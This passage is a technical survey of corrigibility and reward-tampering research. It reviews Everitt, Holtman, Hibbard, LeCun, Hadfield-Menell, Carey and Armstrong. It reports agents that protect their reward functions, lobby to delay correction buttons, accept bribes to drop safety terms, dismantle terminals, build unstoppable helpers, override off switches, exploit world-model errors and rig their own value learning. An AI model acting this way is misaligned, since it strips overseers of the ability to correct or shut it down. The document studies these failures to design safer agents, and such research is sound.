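A current-reward agent maximises a different sum whenever its reward function changes. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after an update, push them out again to make room for a diamond. Everitt and his co-authors call this time-inconsistency. (A change in the world model can also make an agent abandon its plans.)

An agent can respond to time-inconsistency (TI) in two ways. A TI-considering agent, which is the same as the realistic agent, takes its own future changes of mind into account. In effect, it treats itself at the next step as a different decision-maker whose goals it can influence. In the causal influence diagram, a path runs from its first action to the next reward function, then to the next action, the next state, and finally the reward that the first reward function assigns. Protecting the reward function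 is therefore a possible instrumental goal. On the board, this agent walks round the user, stays off the tiles and gathers rocks.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will choose all its later actions by its current reward function, although its later versions will use whatever function they have then. No path in its diagram leads from the next reward function to the reward it is now maximising, so it has no reason to protect the function or to change it. On the board, it sets out to collect rocks, passes the user, receives the corrected parameters and then gathers the diamond.

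The TI-ignoring agent closely resembles the ignorant agent, which the 2016 paper treated as a hazard. The later work treats the same indifference to changes in the reward function as useful because it considers a user who wants to make corrections. Everitt and colleagues let the designer choose between a TI-considering agent, which guards its reward function against accidents, and a TI-ignoring agent, which lets people change it. Both agents judge plans by their current reward function, but they differ in what they assume will follow from their actions, which is also where causal and evidential decision theory differ.

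The good outcome on the board depends partly on the layout. The user stands on the direct route from the agent's starting cell to the rocks, so the agent is corrected on its way to do the wrong thing, without seeking correction. If the user had been standing in a far corner, the agent would have gone straight to the rocks and kept its mistaken reward function permanently. Similarly, if a parameter tile lay on the shortest route, the agent would step on it. An agent designed instead to treat its reward function as uncertain evidence about what the user wants would go to the user at once.

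So with a TI-ignoring agent, people must notice the error and reach the agent in time to correct it. The agent won't hide from them, but it has no reason to tell them that anything is wrong.

### Three assumptions

The claims about both agents depend on certain arrows being absent from the diagrams. Everitt and colleagues state these absences as three assumptions about the reward function.

**The reward function must be private**, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This fails if other people can inspect it, because the agent may then alter it to convince them that it will cooperate. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates a simpler case, in which a realistic agent runs a car factory and receives a reward of 2 for each petrol car. A creature called the Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes a safety term from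 its reward function. The agent refused four cars but accepted six. An agent that protects its reward function will still change it if doing so scores higher under the current one.

**The reward function is uninformative.** The agent must not be able to learn anything from it about how the world works. If the user's reaction to a changed setting would reveal something useful, such as a short cut across the board, a TI-considering agent may change the setting just to see what happens. A TI-ignoring agent does not need this assumption, since it plans as if it will never observe the later settings.

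**The reward must be state-based**, meaning that it depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function the agent has at the time. Another of Holtman's agents breaks this rule because, to make bribery harder, he subtracted 10,000 from the reward whenever the reward function changed. The lowest bribe the agent accepted in his trials rose from 6 cars to 5,006, but such an agent values keeping its reward function as an end in itself. Holtman warns that it could devote a lot of resources to guarding against giant meteorites, or hand over two cars to anyone who made a barely credible threat to alter the function. A TI-ignoring agent with the same penalty would have a reason to avoid the user after all.

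Everitt and his co-authors accept that many real settings will not fully satisfy the assumptions, and recommend judging each case separately.

### Holtman's agents

Holtman wanted the agent to accept new goals from people while protecting the mechanism for supplying them. In his example of a car factory, an electric car is worth 1. People are due to press a button after the sixth step, which makes each petrol car worth −2 from then on. The agent can make nine cars instead of ten in a step and use the savings to lobby for a delay. Without a safeguard, it lobbies whenever lobbying has any effect, and if it is persuasive enough, the button is never pressed.

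One remedy is to adjust the rewards. In simulations at one level of lobbying power, the agent stopped lobbying when electric cars were worth exactly 2 after the button press. At 1.5 it still lobbied to delay the press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one. A designer would have to know the right number in advance, and if people chose it later, the agent could lobby over that choice too. Holtman therefore used an idea from the researcher Stuart Armstrong and had the agent calculate the adjustment itself when the change happens.

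Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, extends the design to repeated updates. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at general problem-solving.) A permanent "container" reward function holds a replaceable "payload" function, which people can update from a terminal. At the step when an update takes effect, the container pays

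$$R_{\text{container}}=R_{\text{new}}+V_{\text{old}}-V_{\text{new}}$$

$V_{\text{old}}$ is what the agent could have expected from then on by pursuing the old payload forever, and $V_{\text{new}}$ is what it can expect from pursuing the new one. At other steps, the agent receives only the payload reward.

In a factory that runs for three steps without discounting, building ten petrol cars a step earns the agent 20 + 20 + 20 = 60. If the update comes after the first step, the agent earns 20 and then 10 + 10 from electric cars. The compensation is 40 − 20 = 20, which brings the total back to 60. The agent therefore gains nothing by hastening or delaying the update, and in the basic factory simulation it stopped lobbying at every level of lobbying power. Its drive to preserve its goals now leads it to protect the container, including the part that lets people replace the payload.

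*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gets the same behaviour without the compensation term. The agent learns as accurate a model of its surroundings as it can, then plans in a deliberately altered copy. Holtman compares two agents that can either make ten paperclips or type a new reward function into their terminal, which would give them a reward of $10^{10000}$ per step. The agent that plans in the accurate model types in the new function, and it would fight the people guarding the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. In the altered model, the terminal's present signal sets the reward for every future step. The other agent therefore makes paperclips, because typing in the new function would lose it ten paperclips now without changing any later reward. When people update the terminal, the agent starts planning from the new signal. This is the same change from $\Theta_t$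 to $\Theta_k$ as before, made by redrawing arrows in the agent's planning model.

The same method can be used to make a stop button. Pressing the button stops the agent, but in the altered model the agent uses for planning, it carries on working afterwards. The agent therefore has no direct reason to prevent the press, even if the model correctly predicts that someone is about to press the button.

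### What the edited model costs

Holtman proves that his 2020 agent always takes the action it would take if its present payload were never going to change. He calls this "bureaucratic blindness", after civil servants who keep awarding a grant until the day its abolition takes effect. In one simulation, the agent interrupts production at the sixth step to build extra equipment for petrol cars. The update arrives immediately afterwards, and the agent never uses the equipment. In another, it skips maintenance on the machinery for electric cars. The machinery breaks at the tenth step, leaving the agent unable to make anything that earns reward. TI-ignoring agents in general share this fault. On a board where a rock could crush the diamond, such an agent might crush the diamond one step before the user asked for diamonds.

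With a penalty for losing the ability to make electric cars, the agent does the maintenance again. But the penalty protects only that ability, so a designer who wants a flexible factory has to list the other products it might one day need to make.

The compensation also doesn't always stop the lobbying. To calculate $V_{\text{old}}$, the agent imagines a future in which it ignores the update and keeps building petrol cars. In a second version of the factory, the people in that imagined future decide the terminal is broken and disable the petrol machinery by force. Lobbying in the real factory can then benefit the agent because of its effect on the imagined one. The agent lobbied at some intermediate levels of lobbying power and stopped again at higher ones. It lobbied even though it provably met all the formal requirements for accepting correction that Holtman had adopted or added, which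 suggests that the requirements are too weak.

The indifference also covers only the terminal's signal, so the agent may still dismantle the physical terminal for scrap. Holtman suggests putting it far from the factory and keeping cheaper scrap nearby. An agent that plans to coerce people into making paperclips may block the stop button first, because its threats will work better if people can't reach the button. It might also build other agents to help it, and it would have no reason to give them stop buttons. Holtman adds a limit that halts the main agent if its expected score rises too high, but this would not halt a helper already running. In 2021 he described the general problem of stopping such helpers as unsolved.

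### How far anyone has tested it

The evidence consists of proofs and small simulations. Everitt and colleagues published code for the board with parameter tiles and pseudocode for their agents, but their claims about the board concern what optimal agents would do. They also cite work suggesting that two standard learning methods may already tend towards different responses. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent goes on to take, may be TI-considering. Q-learning, which learns from the best action available at the next step, may be TI-ignoring. If so, a designer who picks a training algorithm for other reasons could also be determining how the agent treats correction.

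Holtman's simulated factory agents do not learn. They have a perfect model of their toy world and search every possible future, which is useful for exposing incentives but gives little evidence about agents with mistaken models. He also extends the 2020 design to a learning agent and argues that it would be indifferent to control of the terminal from the moment the agent was switched on, however little it had learned. The 2021 paper presents designs without new simulations.

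These works date from 2016 to 2021, and none tests the agents that companies build on large language models in 2026. Holtman expects his designs to fit most naturally into systems that already plan with an explicit model and reward function. A deployed language model usually has no reward function, so engineers would have to add one, and a planner that uses it, before the choice between $\Theta_t$ and $\Theta_k$ could arise.

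## The view that reward should be computed from the agent's beliefs

An agent that uses current-reward optimisation can still feed its reward function false observations, as the chess agent does when it hacks its display. A designer can respond by computing reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proposed this as an answer to Ring and Orseau's delusion box, a device that lets an agent choose its own observations.

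Hibbard took the idea from ordinary human motives. He wants his dogs to be happy, and when they are out of sight he relies on a mental model in which they are resting in the kitchen. Watching a film gives him false observations, but he knows that films are make-believe, so they don't change what he thinks about the dogs.

### Utility in two steps

Hibbard's agent first infers a model of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations:

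$$q_0=\arg\max_{q}\,P(h\mid q)\,2^{-|q|}$$

Each $q$ is a candidate program for the environment, $|q|$ is its length in bits, and $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that it would produce the history. AIXI keeps a weighted mixture of programs, but this agent keeps only the one that best combines fit and brevity. It then computes utility from that model:

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

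Here $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states, which can include things the agent has never observed. The agent weights the worth of each $z$ by its probability.

On the dim board, an agent gains nothing by faking an observation if its reward is computed from its beliefs. An object there has a 0.25 chance of being the diamond, and the camera's label "diamond" raises that to about 0.57. Suppose the agent tapes a picture of a diamond over the lens. The camera now labels every diamond and every rock "diamond", so the chance stays at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25. The tape would benefit an agent whose reward is computed from the label, but an agent whose reward is computed from its beliefs still expects −0.5 per step from pushing the object into the goal area, and it can no longer use its camera to tell diamonds from rocks. This works only if the model includes the effects of the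 agent's actions, because the agent has to know about the tape to discount the picture.

### A worked example

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the agent has to predict a hidden true-or-false variable, which can be pictured as a lamp behind a window. Every fourth step, the lamp is set to on or off at random, and it doesn't change in between. At each step, the agent guesses whether the lamp will be on at the next step, and earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The agent sees the lamp unless it turns on a delusion box, which shows it whatever it has chosen to see.

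The agent begins with a training period in which it only learns a model. If it uses the box for a step or two between draws and then switches it off, the lamp is in the same state as before. Something other than the observation must have stored that state, so the agent's model needs separate variables for the lamp and the picture. After training, the agent adopts the utility function its designer wrote in advance, which refers to "the environment variable that is observed". In the learned model, that description matches the lamp.

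With the box off, the agent guesses correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance of being right on the other, so it averages 0.875. With the box always on, it has only an even chance on every step, so it averages 0.5. The bottom row of the table gives Hibbard's figures, and the top row gives the figures under the same rules for a utility function that checks the guess against the picture.

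| What the guess must match | Box off | Box always on |
|---|---|---|
| The observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The lamp in the learned model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The agent avoids permanent delusion only because it needs the information, and it needs to look only once after each draw. It would therefore lose nothing by using the box on the other three steps. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would not need to keep observing. In his other example, the agent has a steadier reason to observe, because its target is never visible and old observations become less reliable, as the world has a 1% chance at every step of departing from its usual cycle.

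His examples are demonstrations, not a proof that agents of this kind avoid delusion in general. The designer also has to describe the target before the agent has a model. The designer can supply the whole model for chess, but knows only some of what an agent will find in the physical world. The description there might be "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", with photographs and an address to help identify him. If nothing in the learned model matches the description, the agent fails or keeps searching.

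### Beliefs compared with full histories

Everitt and colleagues turned Hibbard's proposal into a general design in which the reward function takes the agent's belief state (in some agents, the internal state of a neural network) as input. Observations then affect the reward only by changing the agent's beliefs.

On the board with fake diamonds, the agent sees the real diamond before it adds any fakes, and trying to add a fifth fake clears its view again. A model trained to predict future observations therefore predicts better if it tracks the real diamond, and a reward function can use that part of the belief state. If the fakes were permanent, tracking the diamond might not improve the model's predictions, and the belief state might not contain the information needed to compute the reward. The designer can encourage the agent to gather evidence by giving reward only when the belief state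 makes it clear that the diamond is in the goal area.

The alternative is to compute reward from the full history of actions and observations. In principle, this is at least as powerful, since a belief state cannot contain more information than the history it summarises. In practice, a belief state is much shorter and contains everything the agent uses to plan, whereas a reward function that takes the full history must infer the diamond's position from a long record of images and moves. One advantage of the history is that its camera images keep their format when the agent's model changes, which may not be true of belief states. Everitt and colleagues leave open which kind of reward function will be easier to design or train, and suggest that the best ones may use both beliefs and history.

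A belief-based reward prevents input tampering only if the reward function interprets the belief states correctly. Otherwise the agent can earn reward by getting into a belief state that the function misinterprets.

### When a better model reverses the reward

Such a misreading can occur without any action by the agent. Suppose that in state 1 the diamond is inside the goal area and in state 2 it is outside. The agent's model represents 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and the reward function returns the first number, 0.9. Further training then produces a model that lists the states in the opposite order, so the same confidence becomes (0.1, 0.9) and the unchanged reward function returns 0.1. If the agent now pushes the diamond out of the goal area and is sure that it has done so, its belief state becomes (1, 0) and it receives a reward of 1 per step for doing the opposite of the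 task.

This is the time-inconsistency of the previous section with a new cause, and an agent can respond in the same two ways. A TI-considering agent foresees that a later version of itself would push the diamond out. That future scores badly under its present model and reward function, so it may try to keep that model. It could resist an update that would make its predictions more accurate, because it cares about how its later versions will behave. It would not object if the update came with a matching change to the reward function.

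A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present model will choose all its later actions. If the designer also stops it from treating future models as evidence about the world, the agent has no reason to preserve its model or to change it. Everitt and colleagues derive this for a fixed reward function and a model that affects the world only through the agent's own actions. But this indifference doesn't fix the reward function, so unless somebody updates that too, the agent will accept the new model and then push the diamond out.

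Hibbard's agent automatically fits its model to its past, rather than choosing whether to update it. He points out that an agent cannot use its current model's predictions to judge a more accurate model. His design also matches the designer's description to the new model after each update, but the description may not pick out the same thing as before. This problem is most pressing for systems that revise their own models when predictions fail, which Chu and colleagues place at the top of their scale of world models.

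### LeCun's architecture

The best-known plan for a complete agent of this kind comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then at Meta. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent driven by objectives inside it, not by external rewards. It tries to minimise a cost, which he calls energy, so a low cost plays the part of a high reward. The main modules are these:

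- The perception module estimates the present state of the world from the sensors.
- The world model fills in what perception has missed and predicts the states that would follow from a series of actions. It works with an abstract representation and, ideally, can produce several possible futures.
- The intrinsic cost is a fixed function that training cannot alter. It takes an estimated or predicted state and returns the agent's immediate discomfort, such as pain, hunger or the presence of an obvious danger.
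- The critic is trainable. It uses past states and costs, which a short-term memory stores, to predict how much intrinsic cost will follow from a state.
- The actor proposes series of actions and looks for the one with the lowest predicted cost.
- The configurator adjusts all the other modules to suit the task.

In simplified form, the actor solves

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(\hat s_{t+1}),\qquad \hat s_{t+1}=f(\hat s_t,a_t)$$

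where $f$ is the world model, $\hat s_t$ is an estimated or predicted state, and $C$ is the intrinsic cost plus the critic's estimate. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, so that the actor can calculate how a small change in each action would change the total cost and adjust the whole series accordingly. It then carries out the first action, or the first few, before planning again. For rocks and diamonds, the intrinsic cost could be the number of rocks minus the number of diamonds in the goal area of the predicted board.

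LeCun argues that this design is safe because its objectives are built in and every plan has to satisfy them. In a talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the blog Language Log, he asks for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", the method he says is used to make large language models safe. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* says the intrinsic cost would penalise violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints, among other things. A plan that broke such a constraint would have a high predicted cost, so the actor would reject it before acting. In a conference session summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun compared the remaining risk to that of air travel, which careful engineering and regulation keep low.

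The argument works only if someone can write the fixed cost. LeCun suggests that this cost could be low when the agent perceives joy in nearby humans, which would motivate empathy. The agent could then lower its cost by helping people, but also by seeking out people who are already cheerful or by making everyone smile, depending on what its perception module classifies as joy. LeCun gives no function that would distinguish these cases.

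Even a well-written intrinsic cost would take its input from modules that keep learning. The cost cannot be retrained, so it cannot adjust when the representation changes, which is the (0.9, 0.1) problem again. The configurator makes this worse because it can change the representation from one task to the next. LeCun also allows the configurator to modulate the intrinsic cost itself, so a guarantee about the fixed cost would have to cover the configurator too.

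The critic, a learned module, is another gap in the guarantee. If the actor looks only a few steps ahead, the critic has to estimate all the later consequences. Dawid and LeCun's *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) represents the influence of culture, norms and other people as changes to the critic. On that account, much of what would make an agent considerate is in the critic, which training can change.

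### What researchers have built

By 2026 researchers had built the central parts of this design on a small scale. LeCun's preferred kind of world model is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. LeCun and Manyika (2026) explain in *Learning Abstractions* that an encoder turns an image into an abstract representation and a predictor learns to forecast the next representation, so the system can leave out unpredictable details. The main difficulty is collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same representation, making prediction trivial.

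*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) lists several systems that plan with such representations, including V-JEPA 2-AC, DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, which LeCun co-wrote. The user supplies an image of the goal, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted result has a representation close to that of the image. These systems include perception, a world model and an actor, but their cost function is a distance to a goal image. That is far simpler than the hard-wired drives and guardrails of the 2022 proposal, so success with these planners is not yet evidence for LeCun's safety case.

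They do provide evidence of another weakness. A guardrail that checks predicted states can catch only the violations that the world model predicts, and a planner may favour plans whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly.

### Winning in the model and losing in the game

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives a clear case in a scenario from the video game *Doom*. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the agent scores one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100. An average score above 750 counts as solving the task.

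Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next frame and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned model before testing it in the real game. In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing, or that made fireballs vanish as they formed. These tricks relied on errors in the model and did not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could also read the model's hidden state, which is like giving a player access to the game's memory.

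They tried to make the errors harder to exploit by adding randomness to the model's predictions, controlled by a setting called temperature. The table gives the average score and its spread at each temperature.

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
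| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, slightly more than the two controllers that were nearly perfect inside the model. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so the controller had nothing to learn from. At 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, so the controller did better in the real game. At higher temperatures, the added randomness made the model too hard to learn in. Finding the best temperature required playing the real game.

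The scoring rule in this experiment was correct, and no one had tampered with anything. The agent earned points for surviving in a world where its beliefs about survival were false. A belief-based reward gives no protection here, because the reward function uses the same false beliefs as the planner.

### Longer searches, worse plans

Later work has found the same weakness in planners that search for actions directly. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) studied the method LeCun proposes for his actor, which adjusts actions by following the gradient of the predicted cost. Nothing keeps the adjusted actions close to those in the training data, so the search often pushes the model into states that are rare or absent in that data. Small errors then build up as the model predicts further ahead. One of their remedies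 is to correct the planner's trajectories and retrain the model on them, which extends the range of states it can predict.

Tian and colleagues measured how well a planner's plans work as its search goes on. Their standard planner samples 300 series of actions, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples again around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. They ran the current plan in a simulator after every round. In a task where an agent has to go through a door in a wall, the plans succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Some plans with a low predicted cost are good, but others have one only because the model underestimates their cost, and a longer search finds more of these.

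In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. The models' predictions were little help in spotting these failures. On the wall task, the predicted cost separated good plans from bad ones about as well as chance.

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on that task to the training data. The recorded positions showed the agent moving half as far as it moved in the images, and the model had learned both. The planner exploited the discrepancy by choosing actions that were too large. Retraining with corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%, but a designer can correct the data only after finding the error.

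Their own remedy adds a small network and leaves the world model unchanged. The network takes two successive predicted states and estimates the total movement that would connect them. If this estimate doesn't match the actions in the plan, the planner adds a penalty. Success on the wall task rose to 76%, compared with 61% when they penalised plans on which five versions of the model made different predictions. The check did not significantly improve the six planners that were already sound, and the success rate of one of them fell from 67% to 52%.

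Letting the agent observe the result of its actions and plan again also helps. On the wall task, when the agent could stop searching after ten rounds, act, observe the result and make a second plan, it succeeded 88% of the time without the check and 89% with it. But a second plan doesn't help if the first has already done something irreversible, such as crushing the diamond.

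## The view that the true reward is unknown and must be learned

In LeCun's architecture, the designer must write the intrinsic cost before the agent runs. A designer who can't write it may still be able to list the reward functions people might have and let the agent infer the right one from people's behavior. The agent then has beliefs about the reward as well as about the world.

Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown parameters of the reward function and $D$ for something a person does or says. The agent starts with a prior $P(\theta)$ and revises it by Bayes' rule:

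$$P(\theta\mid D)\propto P(D\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)$$

The likelihood $P(D\mid\theta)$ is a model of how a person with reward function $\theta$ behaves, and the designer has to supply this model.

Suppose an agent on a board with several rocks and diamonds thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds (+1 for each diamond, −1 for each rock) or rocks (the reverse). It sees the user push a diamond into the goal area. The agent assumes users sometimes make mistakes, so a user who wants diamonds would do this with probability 0.8 and one who wants rocks with probability 0.2. The probability that the user wants diamonds rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and pushing in another diamond now adds an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per step.

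Uncertainty about reward changes an agent's behaviour only when the agent can still learn more about the reward. If no more evidence could arrive, the agent could replace the two hypotheses with their weighted average and behave the same way.

### A game with a shared reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, usually on the assumption that the behaviour is close to optimal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in using it to give a robot its goals. First, the robot may adopt the person's reward as its own, but a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning shouldn't end up wanting coffee itself. Second, the assumption of near-optimal behaviour may fail, because someone who knows that a robot is watching may want to teach it rather than do the task efficiently.

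Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, which depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter $\theta$ that only the human knows. The robot's goal is always to maximise the human's reward, and it gets better at doing so as it learns what that reward is.

In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially treats every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples exactly when $\theta$ is below one third. If the robot sees two staples, its expected value of $\theta$ becomes one sixth, so 90 staples are worth an expected 75, against 50 for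 the mixture.

To teach the robot well, the human should sometimes make less valuable items. At $\theta=0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1. But if the human makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9, while if the human makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. The human should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. A robot whose likelihood assumes that the human makes the most valuable items would misinterpret this choice.

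Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that planning for both players reduces to a single POMDP in which $\theta$ is a hidden part of the state. The robot therefore needs to track only the current state and its belief about $\theta$. The proof assumes that the two players can agree on their strategies beforehand, which real people and robots can't do perfectly.

### Why uncertainty might make an agent accept correction

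The same group used this framework to study shutdown. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give the robot three options: act at once and bypass the human, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off for a utility of 0. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off. With $U$ for the action's utility to the human and $\pi(U)$ for the probability that the human allows it, the benefit of waiting over the robot's next best option is

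$$\Delta=\mathbb E[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb E[U],0\}$$

The robot in the earlier example is 80% sure the user wants diamonds. Pushing one in immediately has an expected value of 0.6. If the robot waits, a rational user stops it in the 20% of cases where diamonds are unwanted, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The paper proves that, in general, waiting is never worse when the human is rational, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad.

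Now suppose the user makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$. Waiting is worth $0.8(1-\varepsilon)-0.2\varepsilon=0.8-\varepsilon$, so it beats acting only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.2. In this example, the robot defers only to a user whose error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. At 99% confidence, it would override any user who gets more than one decision in a hundred wrong. The gain from deferring shrinks as an agent learns more about the user's reward. It approaches zero without becoming a loss if the user is perfect, but an agent with a fallible user can reach a point where it does better by acting on its own.

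This is sometimes what a designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't fix the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then not know which actions to propose. In the game, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about the reward. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

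### A mistake the agent cannot doubt

The argument for deference assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true reward function. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programming error affecting all of the hypotheses can remove the agent's incentive to follow shutdown commands.

In his game, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a gamble worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot's code scores the gamble as $2+52\theta$. The faulty robot believes the gamble is worth either 2 or 54. It treats the human's orders as evidence about $\theta$, but it prefers the gamble for either value of $\theta$. In the 5% of cases where the error is present and $\theta=1$, the human loses 50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth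 more than 2, the human's expected payoff is negative whatever orders they give.

An off switch changes nothing, because the faulty robot also treats the shutdown order as evidence about $\theta$. If engineers instead hard-code the robot to obey that order, the human can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an average reward of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal without passing through the place where the switch works, it does so, and the human again expects a loss.

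Carey accepts the earlier theorems, which show that a robot with correct beliefs about $\theta$ does no harm on average by disobeying. But he argues that an off switch is for cases where the designers made a mistake. He would rather rely on one small, verified module than on an entire prior and reward function having no errors. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the resulting dispute over whether this kind of disobedience is a feature or a bug.

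Later work has clarified when these agents will obey, but it has not removed the difficulty. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will obey a shutdown request if, among other conditions, it knows the human's values from its observations and never receives an unnecessary request. Such agents can still often fail a stronger test, which also considers whether they leave the human vigilant enough to intervene. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a no-go result for agents that only maximise expected reward over their beliefs about hidden states. The reward function in this result gives positive scores to some states that people consider catastrophic, while shutdown scores 0 for ever. An agent in one of these states can be unsure which one it is in and still have no reason to shut down. Carey's faulty robot is in the same position, since carrying on is better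 under both of its hypotheses.

### Wanting one answer more than another

Even an agent whose hypotheses include the right one may interfere with its own learning. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, considers an agent that picks the action maximising

$$\sum_{w}P(w\mid e,a)\sum_{u}u(w)\,P(C(u)\mid w)$$

Here $e$ is the evidence so far, $C(u)$ means that $u$ is the correct utility function, and $w$ is a possible world, including everything the agent will do and be told in it. The agent scores each world by the utility functions it would believe correct in that world.

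Armstrong's agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It is split evenly between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is right. It has already worked out that they would say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't, it stays evenly split, causes three deaths and scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So it doesn't ask. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. (An agent that judges its later choices by its present values, as in current-reward optimisation, can avoid asking even when it doesn't know the answer.)

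A capable agent would have subtler methods than staying silent. It could ask the person most likely to give the convenient answer, wait until that person was tired, or use a leading question. It could also choose which of two similar moral dilemmas to present, knowing that people react to them differently.

Ordinary beliefs don't give an agent this opportunity. Someone who is certain that tomorrow's evidence will convince them of a fact should believe it today. Armstrong proposes the same rule for values and calls it "conservation of expected ethics". Under this rule, no action may change how probable the agent expects each utility function to turn out to be, on average. The agent with the cake breaks the rule because it knows the answer but keeps its probability at 50%.

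An agent can satisfy this rule and still avoid useful information. Suppose the agent can make either three of one item or one of the other, and will learn which item is easier to make before it acts. A reliable source offers to reveal that "the moral option is the hard one". On average, this news makes neither cakes nor deaths more likely to be the moral option, so it satisfies the rule. But it would cut the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so the agent avoids hearing it. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any further fact, such as which item is easy to make.

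### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn these ideas into two formal properties. They describe a learning process as a rule that gives each complete history $h$ a probability distribution $P(R\mid h)$ over reward functions. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment $\mu$ settles the reward function and the history only provides evidence about $\mu$:

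$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

A reward-learning process is *riggable* if the average reward function the agent expects to learn depends on the policy it follows, and *unriggable* otherwise.

In one example, a child adopts the career recommended by the first parent they ask. A career in banking gives a reward of 10, and one in medicine gives a reward of 1.

| What the child believes beforehand | Type of learning | Effect of choosing a parent |
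|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on banking or medicine with equal chances | Uninfluenceable | None, since both give the same answer |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | Unriggable but influenceable | May change the answer, but not its odds |
| The mother will say banking and the father medicine | Riggable | Decides the answer |

Now let asking the mother cost 1, whichever career is right.

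| Whom the child asks | Score if banking is right | Score if medicine is right | Career adopted | Score the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banking | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Medicine | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under both reward functions, yet the child asks the mother because it compares a reward of 9 under one function with a reward of 1 under the other. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never sacrifices reward in this way, and that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads the agent to do so.

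Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. As with the news about the hard option, the manipulation changes the link between the reward and another fact, here the side the agent plays, without changing the average reward function.

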